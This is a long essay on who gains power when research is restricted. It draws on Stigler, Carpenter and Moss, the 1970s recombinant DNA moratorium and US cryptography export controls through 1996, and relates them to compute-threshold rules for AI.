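# How research moratoria shift power over science, and the lessons for AI compute controls

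## What changes hands when research needs permission

A research moratorium is a temporary halt to a kind of research. Scientists may agree to one, or a government or funder may impose it. Governments can also restrict a technology without halting it, by requiring people to get a licence before doing certain things, such as exporting a product. Both give someone the power to decide what counts as dangerous work and whether a particular project may go ahead. Often the same people decide how much outsiders learn about the decision.

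The United States has two long histories of restricting research. From the 1970s to 2000 it controlled the export of cryptography, the mathematics and software that keep messages secret. Between 2011 and 2026 scientists and officials paused, reviewed and partly banned gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, in this case ones that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Artificial intelligence now faces export rules for chips, government approval of model releases, and proposals for licensing laws and treaties. Who gains authority when research is restricted is a separate question from whether it should be restricted.

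### Four kinds of control

A voluntary moratorium binds only the people who accept it, and a scientist who breaks it risks little beyond the anger of colleagues. A funding pause withholds public money, as the US government did in 2014 for some gain-of-function experiments, but leaves privately funded work legal. Under a funding pause, whoever controls the grant is the gatekeeper, meaning the person or body that decides whether a piece of work may go ahead.

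An export control requires anyone who wants to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad to get government permission, but the same work at home stays legal. A release licence applies later, when a developer wants to distribute a finished product. American drug companies have long needed this kind of approval, and several proposals would extend it to AI models. The requirement leaves the research legal, but few investors will fund a product that the regulator may keep off the market.

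The cryptography controls were a permission system, not strictly a moratorium. Americans could study, write and use strong encryption at home, but they needed the government's consent to export it. In the 1990s, mass-market software got that consent easily only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. The rules on pathogen research restrained different acts, so the comparison between the two concerns the gatekeepers and their powers.

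### Six questions

The legal form of a control only partly shows who holds power under it. The answers to six questions show the rest. These questions apply to a grant committee as well as to an export office.

1. Who writes the scope, the written definition of what the control covers? A vague definition hands the real choice to whoever interprets it.
2. Who decides individual cases? The office that signs the letter may be following the advice of another.
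3. Who gets an exemption, so that a case the control would otherwise cover goes through?
4. What does the gatekeeper publish: its criteria, its decisions, its reasons, the names of its reviewers?
5. Can an applicant contest a refusal, and before whom?
6. Who ends up better off? The answer may include an incumbent, which is a firm, laboratory or agency already established when the control begins.

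AI rules often set their scope by compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. A rule applies when a training run exceeds a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, one chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. Only a well-funded developer can exceed a threshold that high, and the aim is usually to cover frontier models, those about as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. But compute measures danger only indirectly. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally capable model with less compute, so the authority to revise the threshold matters about as much as the threshold itself.

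### Who ends up better off

The sixth question has its own literature in economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it, contrary to the common belief that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The state has a power to coerce that no firm has, and Stigler argued that an industry often gains more from using that power to keep out new firms than from asking for money, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

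Stigler also recognized that politics gives small firms more weight than a market does, so regulation that serves an industry may not serve its biggest firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. The theory was labeled "regulatory capture" only later; as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, the phrase doesn't appear in Stigler's article.

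*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) examines how a firm can gain by raising the costs of competitors in its own industry. A large firm that cuts prices to ruin its competitors loses money first and may not recover it later. If it raises their costs instead, they cut output, and the large firm can immediately charge more or take their customers. It can do this through product standards and government regulation, among other means. The tactic can be profitable even if it also raises the large firm's own costs. In the paper's model, one dominant firm faces many small ones, and it profits if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a testing rule adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $5 to its rivals' cost of making one more unit. If the market price rises by $3, the dominant firm earns $2 more on each unit. If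 customers respond to higher prices by buying much less, the price may rise by only 50 cents, and the rule reduces the dominant firm's profit too.

Such a rule still needs public support. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published by Bruce Yandle in 1983, describes where that support can come from. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the White House and was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared the repeal of costly rules. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws out of conviction, and bootleggers favour them because they gain customers when legal sellers close. The bootleggers' profit does not make the Baptists wrong about drink, just as a large company's support for a safety rule does not make the rule unjustified.

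### A fixed cost, and what it proves

A licensing rule that costs every firm the same amount is a heavier burden on small firms, relative to revenue. If the rule costs $2 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork, a firm with $10 million in revenue spends 20 percent of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent.

A flat charge helps the large firm in a slightly different way from Salop and Scheffman's main case. It adds nothing to the cost of making one more unit, so small firms that stay in business have no immediate reason to produce less. The large firm gains chiefly if some small firms close or never start. Most of the early work on the subject dealt with variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. Actual rules do seem to help large firms this way, though. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*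 (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies cope far better than small innovators with the cost of proving a drug safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman allows that such rules may do more good than harm overall.

The arithmetic is not evidence of how the rule came about, because the small firm would pay the same 20 percent whether the large firm had drafted the rule, fought it for years or never heard of it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) find that inferring a rule's origins from its effects is a mistake made throughout the research on capture. They criticize, for example, a 1987 article by Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who found that workplace-safety and environmental rules fell harder on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and concluded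 that regulation had become a predatory device. Carpenter and Moss respond with the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

For Carpenter and Moss, capture requires that the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently direct regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging it should do three things:

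- state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

For the $2 million rule, good evidence would be a memo in which the large firm asks for a flat charge instead of one scaled to revenue, a later draft that makes that change, and reason to think the scaled charge would have protected the public just as well. If the agency instead chose the flat charge on its own because it was simple to administer, the large firm has an incidental advantage, which is a benefit an incumbent gets from a rule it did not shape. Lobbying for a rule that serves the public well is influence, but it fails the second part of the test.

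The test is strict enough that it may miss real cases of capture. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding, and Carpenter and Moss concede that even their best American candidate, the old Civil Aeronautics Board, does not clearly pass. They accept this risk because they think false alarms are far more common. In a later ProMarket piece, Carpenter offers a way to make the first part of the test easier, by taking the purpose that Congress wrote into a statute as the measure of the public interest. That helps less with controls that rest on agency policy or executive orders. And where a gatekeeper works in secret, outsiders cannot see the documents that would prove or disprove intent, so a lack of evidence does little to settle the question.

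Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement, and weak when the rule still does some good, but less than it should. They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. A generous exemption can therefore be as much a sign of capture as a heavy licence fee.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1977

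Molecular biologists ran the best-known voluntary moratorium themselves, and it shows how a profession can accept limits and keep most of the authority. By 1973 they could splice DNA from one organism into another, usually into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 eleven of them published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that they were judging potential risks and had few data on actual ones. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to consider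 setting up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting of "involved scientists".

So people who did this kind of work set the scope of the halt. Researchers had no office to apply to, so they had no refusal to contest. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everyone observed the halt.

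The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Three of its five organisers had signed the letter. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should resume behind safeguards matched to the estimated risk. A short list of experiments stayed off limits, including cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

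Formal rules followed on 23 June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health announced guidelines for its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and showers on exit, and added a second scale for how poorly the bacteria could survive outside. Congress passed no law, but researchers who broke the rules could now lose their grants. The people deciding what was safe still came largely from the profession. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) notes that biomedical researchers made up most of the NIH committee that drafted the guidelines. Private companies were not covered, although *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reported that most had chosen to comply.

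Critics objected from the start to who attended Asilomar. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no representative there and wrote to the participants that such decisions had to involve the public. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) summarises historians' later complaint that the conference treated risk as a technical matter and left out ethical and social questions. Shobita Parthasarathy suggests in an editorial, described in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), that the conference's reputation as a model of self-regulation may have made it harder for scientists to take global public concerns seriously.

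There is some evidence that keeping control was part of the purpose. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This partly meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement to show intent. The rest of their test is harder to meet. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were small, so it is difficult to show that stricter outside control would have served the public better.

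In November 1974, with the moratorium in force, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique. Its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise the work led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi reports that Berg knew of the patent plans. Stanford defended the patent as a way to control how others used the technique. The inventors' overlapping roles are awkward, but they do not establish that anyone called the halt to gain an advantage, and the halt bound the inventors too.

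The public did get a say in one place, Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there and announced a meeting about it in the classified advertisements of a local paper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. After the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about the plan in another newspaper, the city council used its public health powers to impose a three-month moratorium on all such work in the city. It then appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board's report of January 1977 let the research go ahead on terms stricter than NIH's, and the city's rules also covered private companies, which the federal guidelines did not. Scheffler finds that the first biotechnology firms in the area came to regard those rules as an attraction. Harvard and MIT had already been through the dispute, and a company that settled in Cambridge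 knew what the city would allow.

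## How the NSA came to review civilian cryptography, 1975 to 1996

The biologists at Asilomar drew up the first limits on their own field, but academics who took up cryptography in the same years found that the National Security Agency (NSA) already considered the subject its own. The NSA deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's secret ones. President Truman created it in 1952 with a secret memorandum, and Congress had passed no law giving it authority over what private citizens did with codes. For decades the agency hardly needed such a law, because almost nobody outside government worked seriously on codes.

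In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key. A year later the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher for unclassified government data that businesses could use too. A cipher scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so the key's length limits how much protection the cipher can give. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), citing a declassified NSA history, reports that the agency pressed IBM, which designed DES, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two settled on 56.

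### Grants, a letter and two secrecy orders

*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) dates the first dispute, over research funding, to 1975, when the NSA asserted that it alone could lawfully fund research on codes and tried to stop the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds basic research, from making such grants. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives a milder version, in which one of the NSF's grantees asked whether the NSA had such a monopoly. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for one. In May 1977, after two NSA representatives visited, an NSF official agreed to send the agency cryptography proposals for comment, but warned that the NSF would not accept objections without reasons.

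The NSA could thus read the proposals, but the NSF still decided which ones to fund. Reading a proposal did not always alert the NSA to a threat. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA had approved an NSF grant that Ronald Rivest of MIT later used to develop the RSA cipher, which now protects much of the internet's traffic. In its internal history, the agency complains that Rivest had worded the proposal too generally for anyone to notice the threat.

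In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing or presenting work on encryption might count as exporting a weapon without a licence, a crime under the arms-export rules. The letter gave only a home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Hellman and two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to speak at a symposium at Cornell that October. Stanford's lawyer concluded that they could legally go ahead. Hellman remembers the lawyer adding that if a court found them guilty, the university could not pay their fines or go to jail for them. The lawyer also thought a tenured professor could bear a long court case better than a student, so Hellman presented the students' work while Merkle and Pohlig stood on the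 stage.

Nobody was prosecuted. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had just become the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone. There is little reason to think the letter was part of a plan, but it still intimidated people because the export rules were so vague that a careful lawyer could not rule out a prosecution.

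In 1978 the government issued official secrecy orders for two civilian encryption inventions. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 required the Patent Office to keep an application secret whenever the head of a defence agency thought that disclosure would harm national security. On 21 April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, issued such an order for a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. Davida could discuss the device only with federal agents, and the penalty for violating the order was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Patent Office did not tell him why it had issued the order, how long it would last, or how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler also received an order. After both cases reached the newspapers, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the engineers'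 in October.

The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes few checks on an agency that wanted a patent application kept secret. The Patent Office could not challenge the agency's opinion, and no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but the Patent Office knew of only three such appeals since 1958, and in each case the order ended before the Secretary made a decision. An inventor working independently of the government therefore had almost no recourse except publicity. Most orders, however, covered work by the government or its contractors. Of the 243 issued in fiscal year 1979, only 43 covered applications that did not already carry classification markings.

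Inman remarked that there would have been no question of a secrecy order if Davida had published the idea in an academic journal. He was right about the law, though the law was odd. An inventor who applied for a patent risked two years in prison for disclosing an idea that a colleague who had not applied could publish freely.

### Review by consent

Inman wanted more power than this. The NSA drafted a bill to restrict cryptographic research along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. According to the agency's internal history, the bill was "dead on arrival". In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the existing arms rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic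 ideas. The opinion stayed unpublished until a House hearing in 1980, where Inman told the members that it was wrong and did not bind the NSA. Under the opinion, a requirement to submit papers before publication might still be constitutional if it came with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards.

The NSA then asked for an outside group to study the problem. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They had no security clearances, so they could not see the evidence for the danger the NSA described. They agreed to accept the danger as a working hypothesis, and the House committee complained that they were taking it on faith.

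The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Its conclusions appeared in 1981 as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981). Under the system it recommended, as Wallerstein describes it, the NSA would choose which research areas to cover after consulting the technical societies, then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each paper promptly and explain, "to the extent feasible", any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could decline to take part or ignore the result.

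Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He objected that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary system might be the first step towards a compulsory one.

Researchers kept the right to choose their problems and to publish over the NSA's objections, but they gave the agency an early look at their papers and let it decide which subjects counted as sensitive. This concession was small on paper and in practice. Wallerstein counts about 46 papers reviewed by 1982, while Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, counts 25 submitted by then. Wallerstein reports that the NSA thought two of the papers had implications for national security, and that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two were settled. The agency was less happy with the arrangement than the researchers were, because it feared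 that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

Accounts of what happened afterwards differ. Pierce judged as early as 1984 that the system had failed. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says that it was still in effect, had led to few requests for changes, and had no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic work. Inman recalled that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Perhaps the procedure remained formally in effect after most authors had stopped using it.

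Grants gave the government more control over cryptography research. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that proposals from Rivest and Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, would probably yield results that could seriously harm national security if published. The NSA offered to fund the work itself. Adleman protested, fearing that the results would end up classified, and the White House eventually decided that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography. Adleman got an NSF grant that December, on the condition that any potentially classifiable result be held back for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, pointing out that it already sent the NSA its cryptography papers whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. It negotiated different terms, so a researcher's freedom depended partly on whether the university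 was willing to contest the conditions.

In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) write that the attempt to control research failed dramatically, but that the government soon saw it could still control which products people used. It could use the export laws to do this, and a company with something to sell could not ignore a refusal as an author could.

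### Getting a product out of the country

The Arms Export Control Act lets the State Department regulate the export of anything on the Munitions List. The list included tanks, missiles, and any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Until 1983 it covered every cryptographic product. The Commerce Department administered a second list, the Commerce Control List, under a different law. That list covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. How easily a software company could export a product depended largely on which list the product was on.

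In the early 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a word processor with built-in encryption to customers in Europe would usually talk to the NSA long before it filed anything. The agency offered to discuss designs early and to sign nondisclosure agreements. The company learned in these talks what it would have to change, but the NSA would not promise to approve a product that did not yet exist.

The company then applied formally to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls. It could ask for a munitions licence, which named the product, the recipient and the permitted uses, or for a ruling, known as commodity jurisdiction, that the product belonged on the Commerce list. The State Department signed the decision, but it sent the technical question to the NSA. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, a 1996 paper by the export lawyers Altman and McGlone, reported that the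 department relied "almost entirely" on the agency to decide which products needed a licence and on what terms. The NSA had more expertise than anyone else in government, but it also had the strongest interest in the answer, because it would have to break the encryption in any product it allowed to be exported.

The State Department sometimes refused exports that the NSA was willing to approve, usually on foreign-policy grounds. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes an American bank that wanted encryption for its own branch in China. The department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm. Companies still tended to blame the NSA for such decisions.

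If the State Department agreed to transfer the product, the government normally reviewed it only once, and the company could then sell it abroad under the Commerce rules. The transfer usually covered only the compiled program. The source code, which a foreign buyer could easily modify, stayed on the Munitions List. The National Research Council sets out how differently the law treated the two lists:

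| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a banned country |
| Court review of licensing decisions | None | By a federal judge or an administrative law judge |
| Similar products available abroad | The State Department may consider them | By law, a factor in the decision |
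| Periodic review of what is listed | Not required | Required |
| Approval before export | Required | Generally not needed |

A company started under the stricter rules and had to persuade the State Department before it could move to the less restrictive list. If it failed, it could not appeal to an independent body. The remaining route was a constitutional challenge, such as the one Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, filed in 1995.

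The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no cryptography but had a socket into which a user could plug some, although the regulations did not mention sockets. Companies knew about this practice and generally did not challenge it. No formal document explained whether putting a program on an American internet server counted as exporting it. In March 1994 the State Department suggested in a letter to one lawyer that posting might be allowed if the file sat in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, beside a notice restricting it to users in the United States and Canada. Under the department's own rules, such advice did not bind it, even in dealings with the person who had asked.

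### The 1992 agreement

By 1992 the software industry was pushing for a general exemption. Representative Mel Levine, a California Democrat, had introduced a bill to allow the export of any commercially available encryption program. Facing that threat, the Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, the industry's trade group, on 17 July 1992. Reason's *Code Words* reported at the time that the NSA had approved two ciphers for export and that companies still needed its permission to export any others. The terms also let industry officials meet the agency twice a year to ask for more.

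The two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, belonged to RSA Data Security of Redwood City, California. The company kept their designs as trade secrets, though both later leaked onto the internet. Software makers had to sign a licensing agreement with RSA to use the ciphers.

The main technical conditions were these:

- The product had to be mass-market software that used RC2 or RC4 with keys of 40 bits.
- If it contained both ciphers, it could not apply them both to the same data, since that might make the result harder to break.
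- Users and other programs could not alter the encryption or the way the product handled keys.
- The method for exchanging keys also had size limits: 512 bits for a public-key system and 64 bits for an ordinary cipher.

To test the product, the State Department then sent the company some data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product, and the department compared the result with the known answer. If the two matched, the product automatically moved to the Commerce list.

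The State Department published these conditions in the October 1992 issue of *Defense Trade News*, its export office's newsletter, and not in the *Federal Register*, where agencies publish regulations. It could change them without inviting public comment. A firm selling a rival cipher had no formal opportunity to ask why both ciphers on the approved list were RSA's.

### What a 40-bit key was worth

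A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 an undergraduate at MIT broke a message encrypted with 40-bit RC4 using one graphics computer that cost $83,000. The program tried about 830,000 keys a second, so trying them all would take a little over 15 days. On average, a search finds the right key about halfway through, and the student found it after 8 days. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, had done the same the previous summer with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, most of which were presumably used for other work during the day.

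Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit DES key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work as trying every 40-bit key. The MIT machine would have needed about 2,750 years. Finishing in 15 days would have required 65,536 of those machines, at about $5.4 billion, although hardware built only for this job would have cost far less. Breaking DES therefore took roughly the resources of a government, whereas a student with a good computer could break a 40-bit key.

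The National Research Council's committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and found none. It thought the limit was most likely a political compromise among everyone involved. Diffie and Landau doubt that it pleased either side. They estimate that in 1992 an ordinary personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month, too short a time to protect a company's product plans. The limit also caused problems for the NSA. Its equipment had to determine in a fraction of a second whether an intercepted message was worth recording, and even weak encryption makes that harder. If a few percent of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, the agency would have had to store a great deal of traffic just to find out what was in it.

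### Whose exemption was it?

RSA clearly gained. A software maker that licensed RC2 or RC4 knew exactly what it had to do to export. The government generally approved products with other 40-bit ciphers too, but it reviewed them one at a time. A company planning a release would pay something to avoid that uncertainty. It is harder to establish whether this was regulatory capture.

Carpenter and Moss's test begins with the public interest. If that means the purpose of the statute, which here was national security and foreign policy, it is hard to argue that the industry pulled policy away from it and that easier exports were therefore corrosive capture. The NSA, the agency with the most to lose, agreed to the terms and kept its control over all stronger encryption. If the public interest is instead the security of ordinary people's data, the agreement improved policy slightly but fell far short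 of what that security required.

Intent is easier to show for the industry than for RSA. The software publishers engaged in ordinary lobbying, backing their request by threatening legislation, and they got part of what they wanted. Accounts differ on who made the deal that favored RSA. *Code Words* and a chronology that the NSA gave the National Research Council name the trade association, while Diffie and Landau describe a deal among the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA itself. None of these accounts reports who proposed limiting the automatic route to RC2 and RC4. RSA's advantage was incidental if the NSA chose those ciphers because it had already studied them. If RSA asked for the limit, the advantage was deliberate, but that alone would not prove capture.

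RSA's later behaviour does not suggest that it was content with its protected position. In early 1996 it announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese government scientists who would write new encryption software. The National Research Council noted that the result might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export, and listed the venture among the apparently legal ways around the controls. This doesn't settle the question, because RSA could have been happy to profit from the controls in 1992 and still have opposed them in 1996. RSA probably disliked the controls and took the best exemption it could get. The NSA gained more from the agreement than RSA did, because it fended off the Levine bill in return for a concession it could accept.

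### The National Research Council's inquiry

The fullest public examination of the export controls came in 1996, from a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The committee took evidence from companies and senior intelligence officials. It concluded that the controls served both to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. American firms applying for an export licence had to show officials how their products worked, often including the source code, so the NSA learned a good deal even from the applications it approved.

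Applicants learned much less, because the government did not have to explain a refusal. In some cases the reasons were so highly classified that telling the applicant would have been illegal. A company that did not know why one design had failed could not tell whether a slightly different one would pass. Almost every industry representative who spoke to the committee, from large and small companies, complained that the process was unpredictable.

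Exemptions went mainly to established institutions. The written rules allowed encryption of any strength in products meant only for banking and money transactions. The committee thought this sensible, because the world's financial system needed protection and banks had been the main customers for encryption when the exemption was written. Other exemptions were practices of the licensing office that did not appear in the regulations. The office generally let companies under American control use strong encryption in their foreign offices, and it let banks and insurers, American or foreign, use it for their internal communications. Because these practices were unwritten, a seller could not find out in advance whether a particular foreign customer counted as American-controlled. One company was still waiting for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices more than a year after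 officials assured it that approval would be automatic.

The committee judged that small companies were the least able to deal with export rules. Large companies had lawyers and experience with the rules, while a start-up had neither and was the most likely to leave encryption out of its product. Legal knowledge was a fixed cost that weighed more heavily on small firms, as audits do. The evidence for this is testimony and common sense, because the committee did not systematically survey the affected firms. Nobody had a good estimate of the total cost either. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum.

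Officials had a reasonable case for the controls, and the committee accepted much of it. It agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Critics cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems that counted 1,181 cryptographic products worldwide. The committee read the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found basic mistakes, such as a British product that accepted a one-character key, though it did not think American security products were better on average. The controls do not fully explain the slow spread, because few Americans used encryption either, and they were free to buy as much as they liked.

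Officials also told the committee that they approved nearly all applications and decided them within a few weeks. Companies described long delays and products they had given up on. Both accounts can be true, because the official figures left out what happened before a company formally applied. By then the NSA had often spent months negotiating changes to the product, and a company that learned in those early talks that it would be refused usually didn't apply. No one recorded the real numbers, but as a hypothetical example, if 100 companies approached the agency, 40 gave up after the first talks and 57 of the remaining 60 got a licence, the official approval rate would be 95 percent, even though only 57 percent of the companies that approached the agency got one.

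The NSA believed its relations with companies were fairly harmonious, but several firms would speak to the committee only in confidence because they feared that open criticism might hurt their next licence application. A very small number said they were comfortable with the system. The committee rightly warned against reading the industry's silence as support, since the companies with the most to say about the licensing office would have to apply to it again.

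The controls also affected the encryption Americans used. American technology companies made about half of their sales abroad, and most did not want to build, sell and support two versions of each product. Netscape did offer two versions of its web browser. The version sold in shops in the United States and Canada could use 128-bit keys, but the downloadable version was limited to encryption that the export rules easily allowed. Most American users had the weaker version because downloading was so much more convenient. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use export controls at least as much for their effect on the domestic market as for their effect abroad. The FBI made a more limited claim, telling the committee in writing that the controls "may well have slowed" the sale of encryption products in the United States.

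## How the encryption controls were relaxed, 1993 to 2000, and what remained

Export controls could only discourage the spread of strong encryption inside the United States. In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a more direct method, offering the public strong encryption designed by the NSA under a system known as key escrow. In key escrow, a third party, in this case the government, holds a copy of each user's key and gives it to investigators who have a court order.

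### The Clipper chip

The first escrow product was the Clipper chip, made for telephones. It encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Trying every key would take 2^24, or about 17 million, times as long as with 56-bit DES. Investigators had a shorter route:

1. The chip encrypted each call with a new session key. It locked a copy of that key with a second key unique to the chip, and sent the locked copy along with the call and the chip's serial number.
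2. An investigator who tapped the call read the serial number and took a court order to two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury. Each held part of that chip's unique key.
3. With both parts, the investigator unlocked the session key and decrypted the call.

The government adopted the system as a voluntary standard in 1994, but hardly anyone else wanted it. Riebe, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Security Policy*, put the total at 10,000 to 15,000 chips, most of which the government bought. Outside cryptographers could not freely examine the secret cipher, and companies expected foreign customers to refuse telephones whose keys the U.S. government held.

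In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw that let users evade the Clipper chip's key escrow system. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, call this the "final death blow" to Clipper. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, doubt that the flaw mattered so much, since the government was still pursuing key escrow in 1997. Blaze's discovery may have helped end the chip even though the policy behind it continued.

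The administration proposed letting private companies hold the keys, and by 1996 it had renamed the idea "key recovery". The new name emphasized a benefit to users, who sometimes lose their keys, and avoided the word "escrow", which people associated with the government holding the keys.

### The move to the Commerce Department

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Exporters had wanted this for years because Commerce applicants normally had better legal protection, but *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) withheld much of that protection. The Commerce Secretary could consider whether foreign companies sold similar products but did not have to, so even a company that could prove a Swiss rival already sold the same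 product had no right to have the proof considered. Clinton also declared that neither the public nor the courts could examine the facts about foreign products without exposing classified information.

The detailed rules followed on 30 December in the Federal Register (1996), whereas the 1992 conditions had appeared in an export office's newsletter. The new rules required officials to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal a refusal within the department but not in court. The usual exemptions for software that was already public or came from basic research did not apply to encryption programs.

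The order also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on the committees that reviewed export policy and disputed licences. The State Department, the Defense Department (which includes the NSA), the Energy Department and the arms control agency could also examine any application. So companies got a new licensing office that was supposed to care more about trade, but the order also gave a say to a department that wanted to preserve wiretapping inside the United States.

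### Stronger encryption in return for a promise

Vice President Gore had announced the other half of the policy on 1 October. For two years, a company could export 56-bit products without key recovery if it committed to building products that had it. The government would review each product once and then grant permission for six months at a time, renewing it only if the company was making progress. A product that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. A company that made no commitment could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits.

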